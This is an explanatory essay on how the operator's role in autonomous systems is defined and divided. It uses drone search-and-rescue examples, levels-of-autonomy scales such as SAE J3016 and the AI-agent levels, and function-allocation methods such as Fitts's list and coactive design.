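# Human-machine teams and the changing role of the operator in autonomous systems

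## What does the operator of an autonomous system do?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions for a period without continuous human control. Driverless taxis, search drones and some uncrewed military vehicles are examples. People still set the destination or search area, watch the machine work, approve some of its decisions and take over when it gets stuck. An operator is a person who directs, supervises or can intervene in the system while it works, whether on board or remotely.

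Autonomy differs from automation, though the line between them is hard to draw. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with a pilot. The pilot sets heading and altitude on the autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, and can easily check the result. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. The drone would have to decide for itself what to do under threat, and the pilot would have no setting to check its decisions against. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction depends on the observer, since both machines run on algorithms.

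A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other to do a job. Many researchers use the term "human-autonomy team" instead. *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming* (2024) defines human-autonomous teaming as crewed and uncrewed agents working interdependently towards a common goal. Lyons and colleagues use a stricter definition that includes communication about intentions and a shared understanding of the task. Under their definition, an automated warehouse cart that plans its own routes around the staff can be highly autonomous without being a teammate.

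Before a human-machine team exists, a concept of operations, or CONOPS, describes how the system will be used, by whom, and who does and decides what in each phase. IEEE (1998), the engineers' standards body, treated it as a document written from the users' viewpoint for buyers, developers, and the people who handle training and staffing. The international standard that replaced the IEEE guide in 2011 defines it more loosely, as a broad outline of an organisation's assumptions or intent for an operation or a series of them (quoted in the systems-engineering reference SEBoK, *Concept of Operations (ConOps)*). For autonomous systems, the first description of the operator's job is partly a guess. The Department of Defense warns that a CONOPS for such systems is hard to envision because there are no experienced operators and no past battles to learn from.

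### Supervisory control

The standard account of the operator's job comes from a 1983 meeting in Sarasota, Florida, where nine specialists discussed what happens to people when computers take over the controls of power plants, aircraft and factories. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of that meeting, describes supervisory control, in which a person sets the initial conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then, and receives information from it. The computer itself closes the control loop, which means it measures, acts, measures the effect and acts again. For example, a drone can hold its altitude in gusty wind without input from its operator.

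Their report also gives a broader definition, which includes computers that turn a command into detailed actions, or condense raw data into a display, without responding to feedback on their own. The operator may be unable to tell the two arrangements apart, because everything the operator sees and does passes through the computer.

The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how capable the staff are. Like a manager, a supervisor cannot follow every event in the system at once. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the resulting behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor".

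They divide the operator's work into five functions: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Sheridan's later list, in the undated essay *Automation*, adds diagnosing problems between monitoring and intervening. He also writes that automation has not replaced people "and never will". The five functions do not depend on that forecast, because they describe what is left for a person to do wherever a person is still involved.

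### One search flight

A river rescue scenario illustrates the five functions. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) describe this scenario for DroneResponse, a system of small search drones they were developing with emergency responders, including firefighters from South Bend, Indiana. The scenario is meant for designers and everything in it goes well, so it shows the intended division of work but not how a real crew would cope.

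*Planning* means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. At the briefing, the firefighters mark the stretch of river to search. They know that people in the water tend to get trapped against obstructions, which rescuers call strainers, or tangled in tree roots on the outer banks, and the drones don't have this information.

*Instructing* means turning the plan into something the machine can execute. The operator, here called the drone commander, gives the drones their search area and their permissions, such as whether a drone that spots a possible victim may start tracking on its own or needs the operator's approval. Agrawal and colleagues count a drone with standing permission to track as more autonomous than an otherwise identical drone without it.

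*Monitoring* begins when the drones take off. A map shows each drone's position and state while its onboard vision model, a program trained to recognise people in images, analyses the camera feed. Monitoring includes small corrections. If a firefighter on the bank notices a strainer, the crew can pass its location to the drones, which then fly lower or slower there to get sharper pictures.

Then one drone detects a person with a confidence above the preset threshold, raises an alert and switches to tracking. The commander looks at the images, confirms the find and notifies the incident commander, who directs the rescue boat. The commander also checks that the tracking drone has enough battery and recalls the others. This is *intervening*, which means breaking into the automatic control loop to stop one task and start another. Intervening is harder when the tracking drone's battery runs low.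 The drone is programmed to fly home for safety, which could leave the victim unwatched, so the commander can forbid the return.

*Learning* starts once the aircraft are back. Search professionals interviewed for *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026) said that after each cycle of a land search, commanders review the debriefs, revise their assumption about where the missing person was last, re-rank the places worth checking and reassign teams. With drones, developers can also use the operator's verdicts on sightings to retrain the vision model or change its settings, and the operator then supervises a slightly different machine on the next flight.

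These functions run at different speeds. Sheridan and Hennessy drew three feedback loops: a very short one within monitoring, an intermediate one from intervening back to instructing, and a long one from learning back to planning. On the river, these loops would take seconds, minutes and the interval between flights. The person's functions vary with the system, and not always as one would expect. In the nuclear plants of the 1980s, automatic safeguards handled the most extreme abnormalities, while the staff took the follow-up actions and handled the less threatening failures on their own.

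### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe the operator's part in the machine's decisions. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody takes part while the system acts. The Department of Defense illustrates "on the loop" with the example of a fleet of warehouse robots that run by themselves until an operator sees something wrong and shuts them down.

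Definitions of the last position, in which the operator is out of the loop, vary. The Department of Defense's definition excludes any human input or oversight. The wildfire paper *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming* allows initial or occasional guidance. If an operator gives a drone a search area and then leaves it unwatched, the operator is out of the loop under the wildfire paper's definition but hard to classify under the military one.

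The shorthand also misleads when people apply it to a whole machine, because one system can pass through all three positions in a single mission. Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, proposed a version of DroneResponse that does so by design. The operator is on the loop while the drones search. Suppose one drone detects a possible victim in snow with a confidence of 0.43, and the training images included little snow. The score itself is then doubtful, since a vision model's confidence can be high even when it is wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The system therefore estimates how reliable the model is in the current scene. If the estimate is low, the drone requests a review before it announces a find. The operator is then in the loop for that decision and can confirm the find, reject it or request more images.

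When several drones raise alerts at once, the operator cannot handle them all, so the system ranks them. Drones lower in the queue act autonomously until the operator can review what they did. The operator is effectively out of the loop for those drones during that time, though Abraham and colleagues do not use that term. They left the full implementation to later work, so their proposal is evidence that engineers can design such shifts in the operator's role, but it does not show how well operators handle them.

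The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, waits for a remote operator to steer it past, and then resumes. Each handover of control between machine and person can go wrong, so the department wants testers to examine the transitions as well as the operating modes. It also wants them to examine the case in which the system depends on a human who does not respond.

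### Workload, awareness and trust

Whether a person can do this work depends partly on workload, the demand a task places on their limited attention and time. In the search environment of *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), one operator assigns a fleet of drones to areas, reads incoming intelligence messages, approves suspected targets and deals with malfunction alerts. These tasks become hard only when they coincide.

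The operator also needs situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. An operator who reaches only the first level knows what is happening but has no reason to act on it. On the river, the commander perceives that a drone has stopped its search pattern, understands that it is tracking someone, and foresees that its battery will run out before the boat arrives.

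Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the machine is in a given situation. The Department of Defense separates trust, a personal attitude that varies with experience and temperament, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure. Sheridan and Hennessy observed earlier that operators act on the trustworthiness they perceive, whether or not their perception is accurate. Operators who trust a system too little spend time checking low-level functions that work, and their distrust can also lead directly to damage. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 search-and-rescue missions with ground robots, reports one operator's memory of a cave run in which the crew lost confidence in the robots' autonomy, took over by hand, and rolled robots over and broke hardware. This is one person's recollection, but it runs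 against the common assumption that human intervention is always the safe choice.

Developers learn about such problems through two kinds of test. Developmental testing takes place during design and building, to find faults and guide changes. Operational testing has representative users work with the system in representative conditions, to judge whether it is fit for its real job. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette et al., 2026) describes a developmental sequence for spacecraft that runs from simulation through the flight processor and physical hardware to orbit. It also describes an obstacle called the "trust gap", in which organisations have tested autonomous systems too little to trust them, and this lack of trust limits further testing.

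### Three time scales of change

The operator's role changes over minutes within a mission, as the drone examples show. Either the system or the operator may prompt the change. For example, a commander who sees fog coming in can withdraw a drone's permission to track on its own, and will then have more decisions to make.

The operator's job also changes between versions of a system, as developers move work from person to machine or back. Five years after the river scenario, researchers in the same Notre Dame circle published a design for searches on land. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) describes how drones handle clues, such as a backpack beside a trail. Language and vision models describe the object, rate its relevance to the missing person and plan a new search task. They then give the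 task to the drone that found the clue, send it to the pool of drones, or have an operator review it while the drone carries on with what it was doing. Software therefore decides which finds a person will look at, whereas the commander in the river scenario looked at every one. The researchers added a separate check because the models can err, including when they judge that no human is needed. This check compares the plan with a probability map of where the person might be, considers the time and battery power needed, and can send a doubtful plan to a human.

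The operator's role can change over months of use even if the machine itself does not. Operators in the 16 search missions reported that they came to manage the robots less closely and trust their autonomy more. This shift happened faster after they watched the robots complete a course on their own that they had previously run as a team. Users also find new uses for equipment. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. It expects users to find new uses for autonomous systems too, and notes that this makes tests based on the original requirements partly obsolete.

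The test results of a human-machine team hold for a particular division of roles. Suppose that in a trial the operator checks every sighting before a drone starts to track, and the team never follows a false target. That result depends on both the drone and the operator. If the next version tracks without asking, or if after three months the operator approves sightings at a glance, the team may perform better or worse, and the trial results don't show which. A software change leaves a record, and for autonomous weapons, the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires further testing of each new or revised operating state. It also requires monitoring for changes in design or environment that call for more testing. But a change in the operator's habits adds no operating state and doesn't alter the design, so a test programme that monitors only the machine can miss it.

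## Do levels of autonomy say who does what?

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale of how much of a task a machine does without a person. Engineers, regulators and buyers use levels as shorthand for how a human-machine team divides its work. Levels are convenient because a number fits into a law or a contract more easily than a concept of operations, the document that describes how a system will be used. But different scales measure different things, and critics argue that a level leaves out most of what one needs to know about the operator's job.

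### Ten levels of deciding

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, for undersea vehicles that people control from a distance. Later writers often cite the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which has these steps:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
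| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from the shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows the suggestion or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoes in time or lets it happen |
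| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Knows what the computer chooses to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The steps between levels change different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the machine does when the person doesn't respond. If the operator is distracted, the machine waits at level 5 but acts at level 6, so this one step may matter more to a tester than several of the others together.

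### Four functions and two drones

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They divided the work into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. These are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The ten levels apply to deciding what to do, and MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* lists the table under "decision and action selection". For the other three functions, Parasuraman and colleagues described a range from low to high.

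The river search drone shows why the division matters. Suppose two versions of the drone both propose to track a possible victim, then wait for the commander's approval.

| Function | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: it flies its own search pattern and aims its own camera | Low: the commander steers the camera |
| Analysing information | High: a vision model detects objects, classifies them and reports likely people | Low: the commander watches raw video and marks anything that looks like a person |
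| Deciding | Level 5: it proposes tracking and waits for approval | Level 5: it proposes tracking and waits for approval |
| Acting | High: it flies the tracking pattern itself | High: it flies the tracking pattern itself |

Both drones are at level 5 on the ten-level scale, but the commander's job is quite different with each. With drone B, the commander sees everything the camera captures and might notice an arm under a branch, but has no attention left for a second drone. With drone A, the commander can look after several drones but sees only what the vision model passes on. If the model scores a real victim below its threshold, it proposes nothing, so the approval step can catch false alarms but not missed victims. A trial that counted only wrongly approved sightings could therefore give drone A an excellent result even if it missed people in the water.

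The level also depends on which decision one rates. Drone A is at level 5 for tracking, which needs the commander's permission, and at level 6 for its automatic return on a low battery, which the commander can forbid. If the commander gives the drone standing permission to track, the tracking decision moves to level 7 and the other three functions do not change.

Rating all four functions is therefore much more informative than giving one number. But the table still doesn't show what either drone does while it waits for an answer, or whether the commander has enough information to give a good one.

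### The six driving levels

The scale with the most influence on the public is the one for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016 from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, defines six levels by the roles of the driver and the machine in the driving task and the fallback. The driving task covers steering, speed, and watching for and responding to events, but not choosing the destination. The fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for.

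| Level | What the system does while engaged | The human role |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2: partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3: conditional | Does all the driving within set conditions and requests help when needed | Need not supervise, but must respond to a request or an obvious failure |
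| 4: high | Does all the driving within set conditions and handles the fallback itself | Passenger or remote dispatcher, with no duty to respond |
| 5: full | Does the same wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Passenger or remote dispatcher, with no duty to respond |

The duties of the person in the car change most on either side of level 3. At level 2, the person must supervise the system while it drives. At level 3, they may look away from the road but must be able to take over in time. At level 4, they no longer have to be ready to take over.

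People often quote SAE International's levels without the qualifications attached to them. A level applies to the feature currently in use, so one car can be at several levels during a single trip. The level also has to come with a description of the conditions the feature can handle, such as roads, speeds and weather. SAE International acknowledges that the level and the operating conditions are separate matters and that it combined them into one scale for simplicity. As a result, level 4 includes both the airport shuttles that have run for decades on enclosed tracks and a driverless car in the middle of a city.

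The 2021 text is still the current edition. ISO, the international standards body, publishes a technically equivalent version. A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, according to the project's entry at DIN, the German standards institute, titled *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

### The case against levels

In its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many studies of levels that the department had funded. The report calls the levels "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and in some respects harmful.

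The Board objects partly because the levels misdescribe missions. A mission consists of many functions, several of which run at the same time, and each can have its own division of work between person and computer. A system can therefore be at more than one level at once, as drone A is when its battery runs low, so a single level can't accurately describe a vehicle for a whole mission.

The Board's other objection is to how levels affected development programmes. Sheridan's early work used levels to describe the state of the interaction at a given moment, but the military services turned them into a roadmap, with each level a milestone on the way to the next. Engineers then built the computer functions that a level seemed to require and paid less attention to the displays and tools that would show operators whether the machine was pursuing the right priorities. When conditions changed in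 ways the functions didn't cover, the services had to add staff. According to the Board, the scale therefore contributed to an increase in human work, although it was meant to chart progress towards reducing it.

The Board drew this conclusion from cognitive science and from what it observed in practice. That is reasonable evidence that the roadmaps went badly, but weaker evidence that the levels caused it. In the same report, the Board also blames rushed deployment, which left little time to refine concepts of operations or train crews. Programmes without levels would have had that problem too.

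The Board proposed replacing levels with three ways of looking at each design. The first is the chain of command, meaning what the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander each delegate to software. The second is time, because the division of work may differ between planning, flight and the return home. The third is trade-offs. For instance, software that produces the best plan for expected conditions may cope badly with a surprise, and software that follows a plan efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan is wrong. The department took up the proposal at least on paper, and Bornstein (2015) repeated the recommendation to an industry audience in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. Levels may have survived partly because they give a design a label, while the Board's approach produces pages of analysis.

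*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) starts from the Board's report and quotes it at length, so it extends the Board's argument but doesn't independently confirm it. Its main addition is to separate two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could have done more alone, but a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them because the consequences of failure were so serious. A machine can also have more freedom than competence. For example, a search drone that can't tell a log from a swimmer but starts tracking without asking would rank higher on the scale than a careful drone that asks first. A buyer who read the scale as a measure of quality would choose the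 wrong drone.

Bradshaw and colleagues list seven objections to levels, and this example illustrates the one they call a failure of order: it isn't always clear which of two machines is "higher". They also object that levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent, encourage people to see simultaneous activities as a sequence, and give designers little guidance. Another objection is that a scale that divides duties between person and machine has no place for what each does to help the other, such as a drone explaining why it has stopped.

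The objection about different kinds of work applies to a single-number scale but much less to the four-function model, which was designed to separate them. The objection about teamwork applies to both the scale and the model.

### What levels are still used for

The driving levels help lawmakers decide whom to hold responsible, which a detailed analysis of functions cannot easily do. SAE International says its standard is meant partly to clarify the driver's role and settle the scope of laws and regulations. The US road-safety regulator adopted the levels as its own categories. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI systems by risk, cites them as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

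Levels of autonomy can specify who does what because they describe the role a person is supposed to have. SAE International gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, a level 1 feature, and stops watching the road. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level depends on the system's design and the instructions to the user, so nobody can determine it just by observing the car. After a crash, the level helps a court decide who should have been watching the road, but it is much less useful to a tester who wants to know whether anyone was watching.

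A level is useful to buyers because of the obligations it implies. A company that orders a level 4 vehicle can expect the manufacturer to build a system that stops safely without help, and can plan its staffing accordingly. J3016 doesn't contain the technical requirements, so the buyer has to add them. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the head of the committee behind the standard compares it to a constitution and leaves detailed definitions to specialised groups. This is a narrower claim than the one the Defense Science Board attacked, which treated levels as a development plan.

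Levels of autonomy give researchers something to vary when they study how automation affects people. A researcher can hold the task constant, change who makes the decision, then make the automation fail and compare how people cope. In a 2018 debate among human-factors researchers, Christopher Miller granted that dividing automation into levels can isolate some of its effects on human performance, but argued that it loses details designers need. Mica Endsley considered levels useful within a broader model. Her slides in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* treat the level of autonomy as one of several choices, along with which function to automate and when.

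Software engineers have recently tried to define levels by how authority is divided, rather than inferring the division from the level. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels using four dimensions of authority, then matches each level to an approximate range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Readers can refer to the dimensions to see what a level means.

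### Levels named after the user

The scales for driving and deciding name their levels after the machine's share of the work, whereas *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names them after what is left for the user to do. AI agents are software systems, built around one or more AI models, that take actions such as browsing the web or running code. To illustrate the levels, Feng and colleagues imagine giving one agent the same request at every level, with the same model, tools and computer. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

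| Level | The user's role | How the request proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the tasks; the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over |
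| 4 | Approver | The agent proceeds alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that requires consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs and switch it off |

"Operator" has a narrower meaning here than it does for drones and vehicles, where an operator may only approve or observe. The names of the other roles can also be confusing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which describes the AI's role instead. The "consultant" in the earlier scale is the machine, which a person calls on for help, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is the person.

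The difference between consulting and approving is useful. When it is time to write the report, a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from it. A level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to approve it. Both agents wait for an answer, but only the level 3 agent lets the user's knowledge shape the options. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and approve without thinking.

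They argue mainly that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it ask before every step, much like the Mars rovers under NASA's close control. They therefore propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which a given agent may operate in a given environment. The certificate would have to be renewed if the agent got a new tool or moved to a new environment.

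To assign a level, they suggest running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then repeating the tasks with increasing user involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. This procedure fits poorly with their own argument. An agent designed never to ask for anything belongs at level 5, even if it makes many mistakes. In the test, it would fail when left alone and succeed only with close supervision, if at all, so it would receive a lower level and look more restrained than it is. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which depends partly on its capability. It would have to be combined with a check on whether the agent stops and asks when it should.

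The ARC framework adopts the five roles and ties stricter controls to higher levels. Feng and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about this, arguing that a level 4 agent that can do something dangerous after a single click of approval is almost as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click.

Naming levels after the user's role forces a designer to give the user a job. A single label is still a problem, because one person can hold several roles in one task. The river commander approves the tracking, collaborates when passing on the position of an obstruction, and observes the rest of the search. The names also don't guarantee that a person is involved. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so the approver at level 4 may be software.

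### Labels that reassure

The public is most likely to encounter the shortest labels, "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that companies and governments use "human in the loop" to suggest safety without describing any control. They model the word "humanwashing" on "greenwashing", which means making a product sound better for the environment than it is.

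Wilson and colleagues argue that supervisory control involves a real loop, which a person can join, but that there is often no such loop when software helps decide who receives a loan or which patient a doctor sees first. Information comes in from many places, a decision goes out, and nothing routinely returns. They think "in the loop" then takes on some of its everyday meaning of being kept informed. A person who only receives information can therefore appear to be in control.

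The label can also have legal effects. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation that adds a person to the process may therefore avoid having to grant those rights, even if the person rarely changes a decision.

Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies as evidence that a human presence doesn't automatically improve decisions. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it when the AI was not. But average performance may hardly reflect rare and dangerous errors, so these results don't settle whether a human reviewer is worth having for them. Wilson and colleagues present no count of misleading labels. They propose surveys and workplace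 observation to find out what people "in the loop" really do.

A drone and its commander do form a control loop, so robots are not their main target. But the questions they want people to ask still apply to drones: who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. Suppose one drone shows its commander a clear image of each possible victim and keeps the spot in view until the commander answers. Another sends a request every minute with only a confidence score. Both drones have a human in the loop and are at level 5, but only the first gives its commander much basis for saying no.

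## How is the work divided when a system is designed?

A level of autonomy describes a division of work that designers have already chosen. They choose it through function allocation, in which they assign tasks, authority and responsibility to people and machines and record the result in the concept of operations. The oldest method of function allocation compares what people do well with what machines do well, and most later methods began as objections to it.

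### Fitts's list

In 1951 ten psychologists advised the US board planning the country's future air-traffic control. In their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) wrote that the decision to build a piece of equipment depends on one question: "What should men do and what should machines do?"

Their answer included a list of eleven abilities. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and other deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once. A designer who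 followed the list literally would give each task to whichever side does it better.

For a river search drone, the rule works well for some tasks, such as giving the machine the job of flying a regular pattern for an hour. But the list assigns perceiving patterns to humans, so a designer who followed it today would have the drone commander watch raw video, even though a vision model can now do much of that work. Fitts and colleagues expected the division of work to change, and warned that they couldn't foresee what machines people would build.

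Fitts and colleagues also knew that whether a person or a machine performs better may depend on conditions. They doubted that people would monitor automatic equipment well, because people grow inattentive when little happens. But they leaned toward people for handling overload, because automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and informed observers thought human switchboard operators would have done better. They admitted that some of their statements were little more than informed opinion.

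*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a critique of this tradition published on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's website, attributes to Fitts three remedies for human weakness: training, design and automation. It argues that the field wanted people to perform as reliably as machines. The foreword to the 1951 report complicates that reading, because it endorses the principle that engineers should make machines for people and includes a reviewer's warning against using the machine as the only model of human behaviour.

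### The work that automation creates

Fitts's list later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject all methods based on it. These methods are based on the assumption of substitution, which holds that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. Like Parasuraman and colleagues, Dekker and Woods hold that automation changes people's work, and they stress that people then have to adapt their skills and routines. They would replace the question of who does what with the question of how to make people and machines "get along together".

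Suppose the developers of the search drone use a vision model to detect victims. The commander no longer scans the video, but now has to choose a confidence threshold, check alerts, learn what kinds of victim the model tends to miss, and decide which drone to attend to when two report at once. None of these tasks existed before, so comparing how well people and models detect victims would not have revealed them.

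The leftover work can also be harder than the original. People often receive the tasks that designers could not automate, according to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the US government. If the automation also reveals little about what it is doing, the person must handle the difficult cases without much of the background.

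This objection is strong against a designer who stops at the list, but weaker against comparing people and machines at all, since nobody would give a tired firefighter an hour of flying in straight lines. An engineer also has to assign a task before working out how the parties will coordinate, and asking how to make them work together doesn't determine who should do it.

Later researchers therefore kept function allocation but widened it. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation means exploring several possible divisions and the trade-offs between them. Those trade-offs involve trust, the quality of the resulting jobs, and how the people divide the work among themselves. *Function allocation in complex systems* says that those who commission, sponsor, build and use the system should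 also take part. For instance, a fire chief who pays for the drones may be counting on a smaller crew, and the engineers need to know that before they assign the tasks.

### What a concept of operations contains

A concept of operations brings these choices together. For the river search, its main parts might look like this:

| Part | What the designers decide | Example from the river search |
|---|---|---|
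| Mission phases | When the division of work changes | Briefing, search, possible find, rescue, return |
| Tasks | What the team must do in each phase | After a possible find: keep the spot in view, judge the images, fix the position |
| Ability and support | Who can do each task, and who could help | The drone holds its position; the commander judges the images |
| Authority and responsibility | Who may decide, and who answers for the result | The commander confirms a find; the incident commander sends the boat |
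| Information | What each party needs, when and in what form | Images, position and remaining flying time |
| Behaviour on failure | What happens if equipment fails or nobody answers | If the radio link drops, the drone marks the spot and circles until its battery limit |
| Staffing and training | How many people, with which skills | One commander who has practised with false and missed detections |

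The order is useful because each part draws on the ones above it, but designers also have to go back and revise earlier parts. For example, if the drone must leave when its battery runs low, somebody has to arrange a replacement, which adds a task to the rescue phase and perhaps a second drone to the crew.

Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023), in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies*, developed requirements for future single-pilot airliners and crewed space missions beyond low Earth orbit. They first studied existing work, using documents to learn what people should do and interviews with experts to learn what people would do. They then modeled the work with an abstraction hierarchy, which sets out its goals, functions and limits, and a decision-action diagram, which shows the order of decisions and where the path can branch.

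An operator's role can depend on whether the designer interviewed the people doing the work or only read the documents. Suppose the procedure in a fire service's manual is to confirm a sighting before calling the boat, but when the water is cold, experienced crews send the boat at once and check the sighting while it is on the way. A designer who had read only the manual would make the boat wait for the commander's approval. A designer who had also interviewed the crews would let the boat leave and have the commander recall it if the alarm was false. The commander's task has the same name in both designs, but a slow answer does much more harm in the first because it delays the boat.

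### Who can help whom

Once designers have a list of tasks, they can ask who is able to perform each one. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) also ask who could help. Their method focuses on designing for interdependence. They distinguish hard dependencies, in which one party can't do the task without the other, from soft ones, in which help, such as a warning to "watch your step", only makes the work faster or more reliable. In their experience, good and great teams often differ in how well they handle soft dependencies.

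Their account also explains how a solution creates new work. A guide dog helps a blind person find the way, but the person now has to tell the dog where to go. Each solution may therefore add a dependency that needs another solution, so designers have to recheck the whole arrangement after every change.

The method's main tool is an interdependence table. Designers break the job into subtasks, write down the knowledge, skills and resources each requires, and list the possible arrangements of one performer and one or more supporters. They then colour each cell. For a performer, green means able to do the task, yellow able but not fully reliable, orange partly able, and red unable. For a supporter, green means that help could make the work more efficient, yellow that it could make the work more reliable, orange that the performer needs the help, and red that the supporter can't help.

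A design team might fill in the table as follows for a drone crew confirming a possible survivor. The ratings are assumptions for this example.

| Subtask | Drone performs | Commander supports | Commander performs | Drone supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a human shape | Yellow: misses some people in unfamiliar scenes | Yellow: may notice a shape the model missed | Yellow: tires, and can watch only one feed well | Yellow: marks shapes for a second look |
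| Hold steady over the spot | Green: corrects for gusts by itself | Red: can't react fast enough from the bank | Red: can't react fast enough from the bank | Not a workable option |
| Judge whether it is a survivor | Orange: gives a score but can't tell a casualty from a bather | Orange: supplies the judgement | Yellow: may misread a blurred image | Yellow: flies lower for a sharper image |
| Fix the position for the boat | Green: reads its own coordinates | Green: names the nearest landing place | Orange: can only estimate from landmarks | Orange: supplies coordinates |

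Only the drone can hold itself steady, and the commander can't help if it does this badly, so engineers should put a lot of effort into making it reliable. A person has to judge the find in either arrangement. Designers have a choice about detection, because the drone and the commander could each catch some of what the other misses. The designers may want to support both arrangements, if the commander has time for the second.

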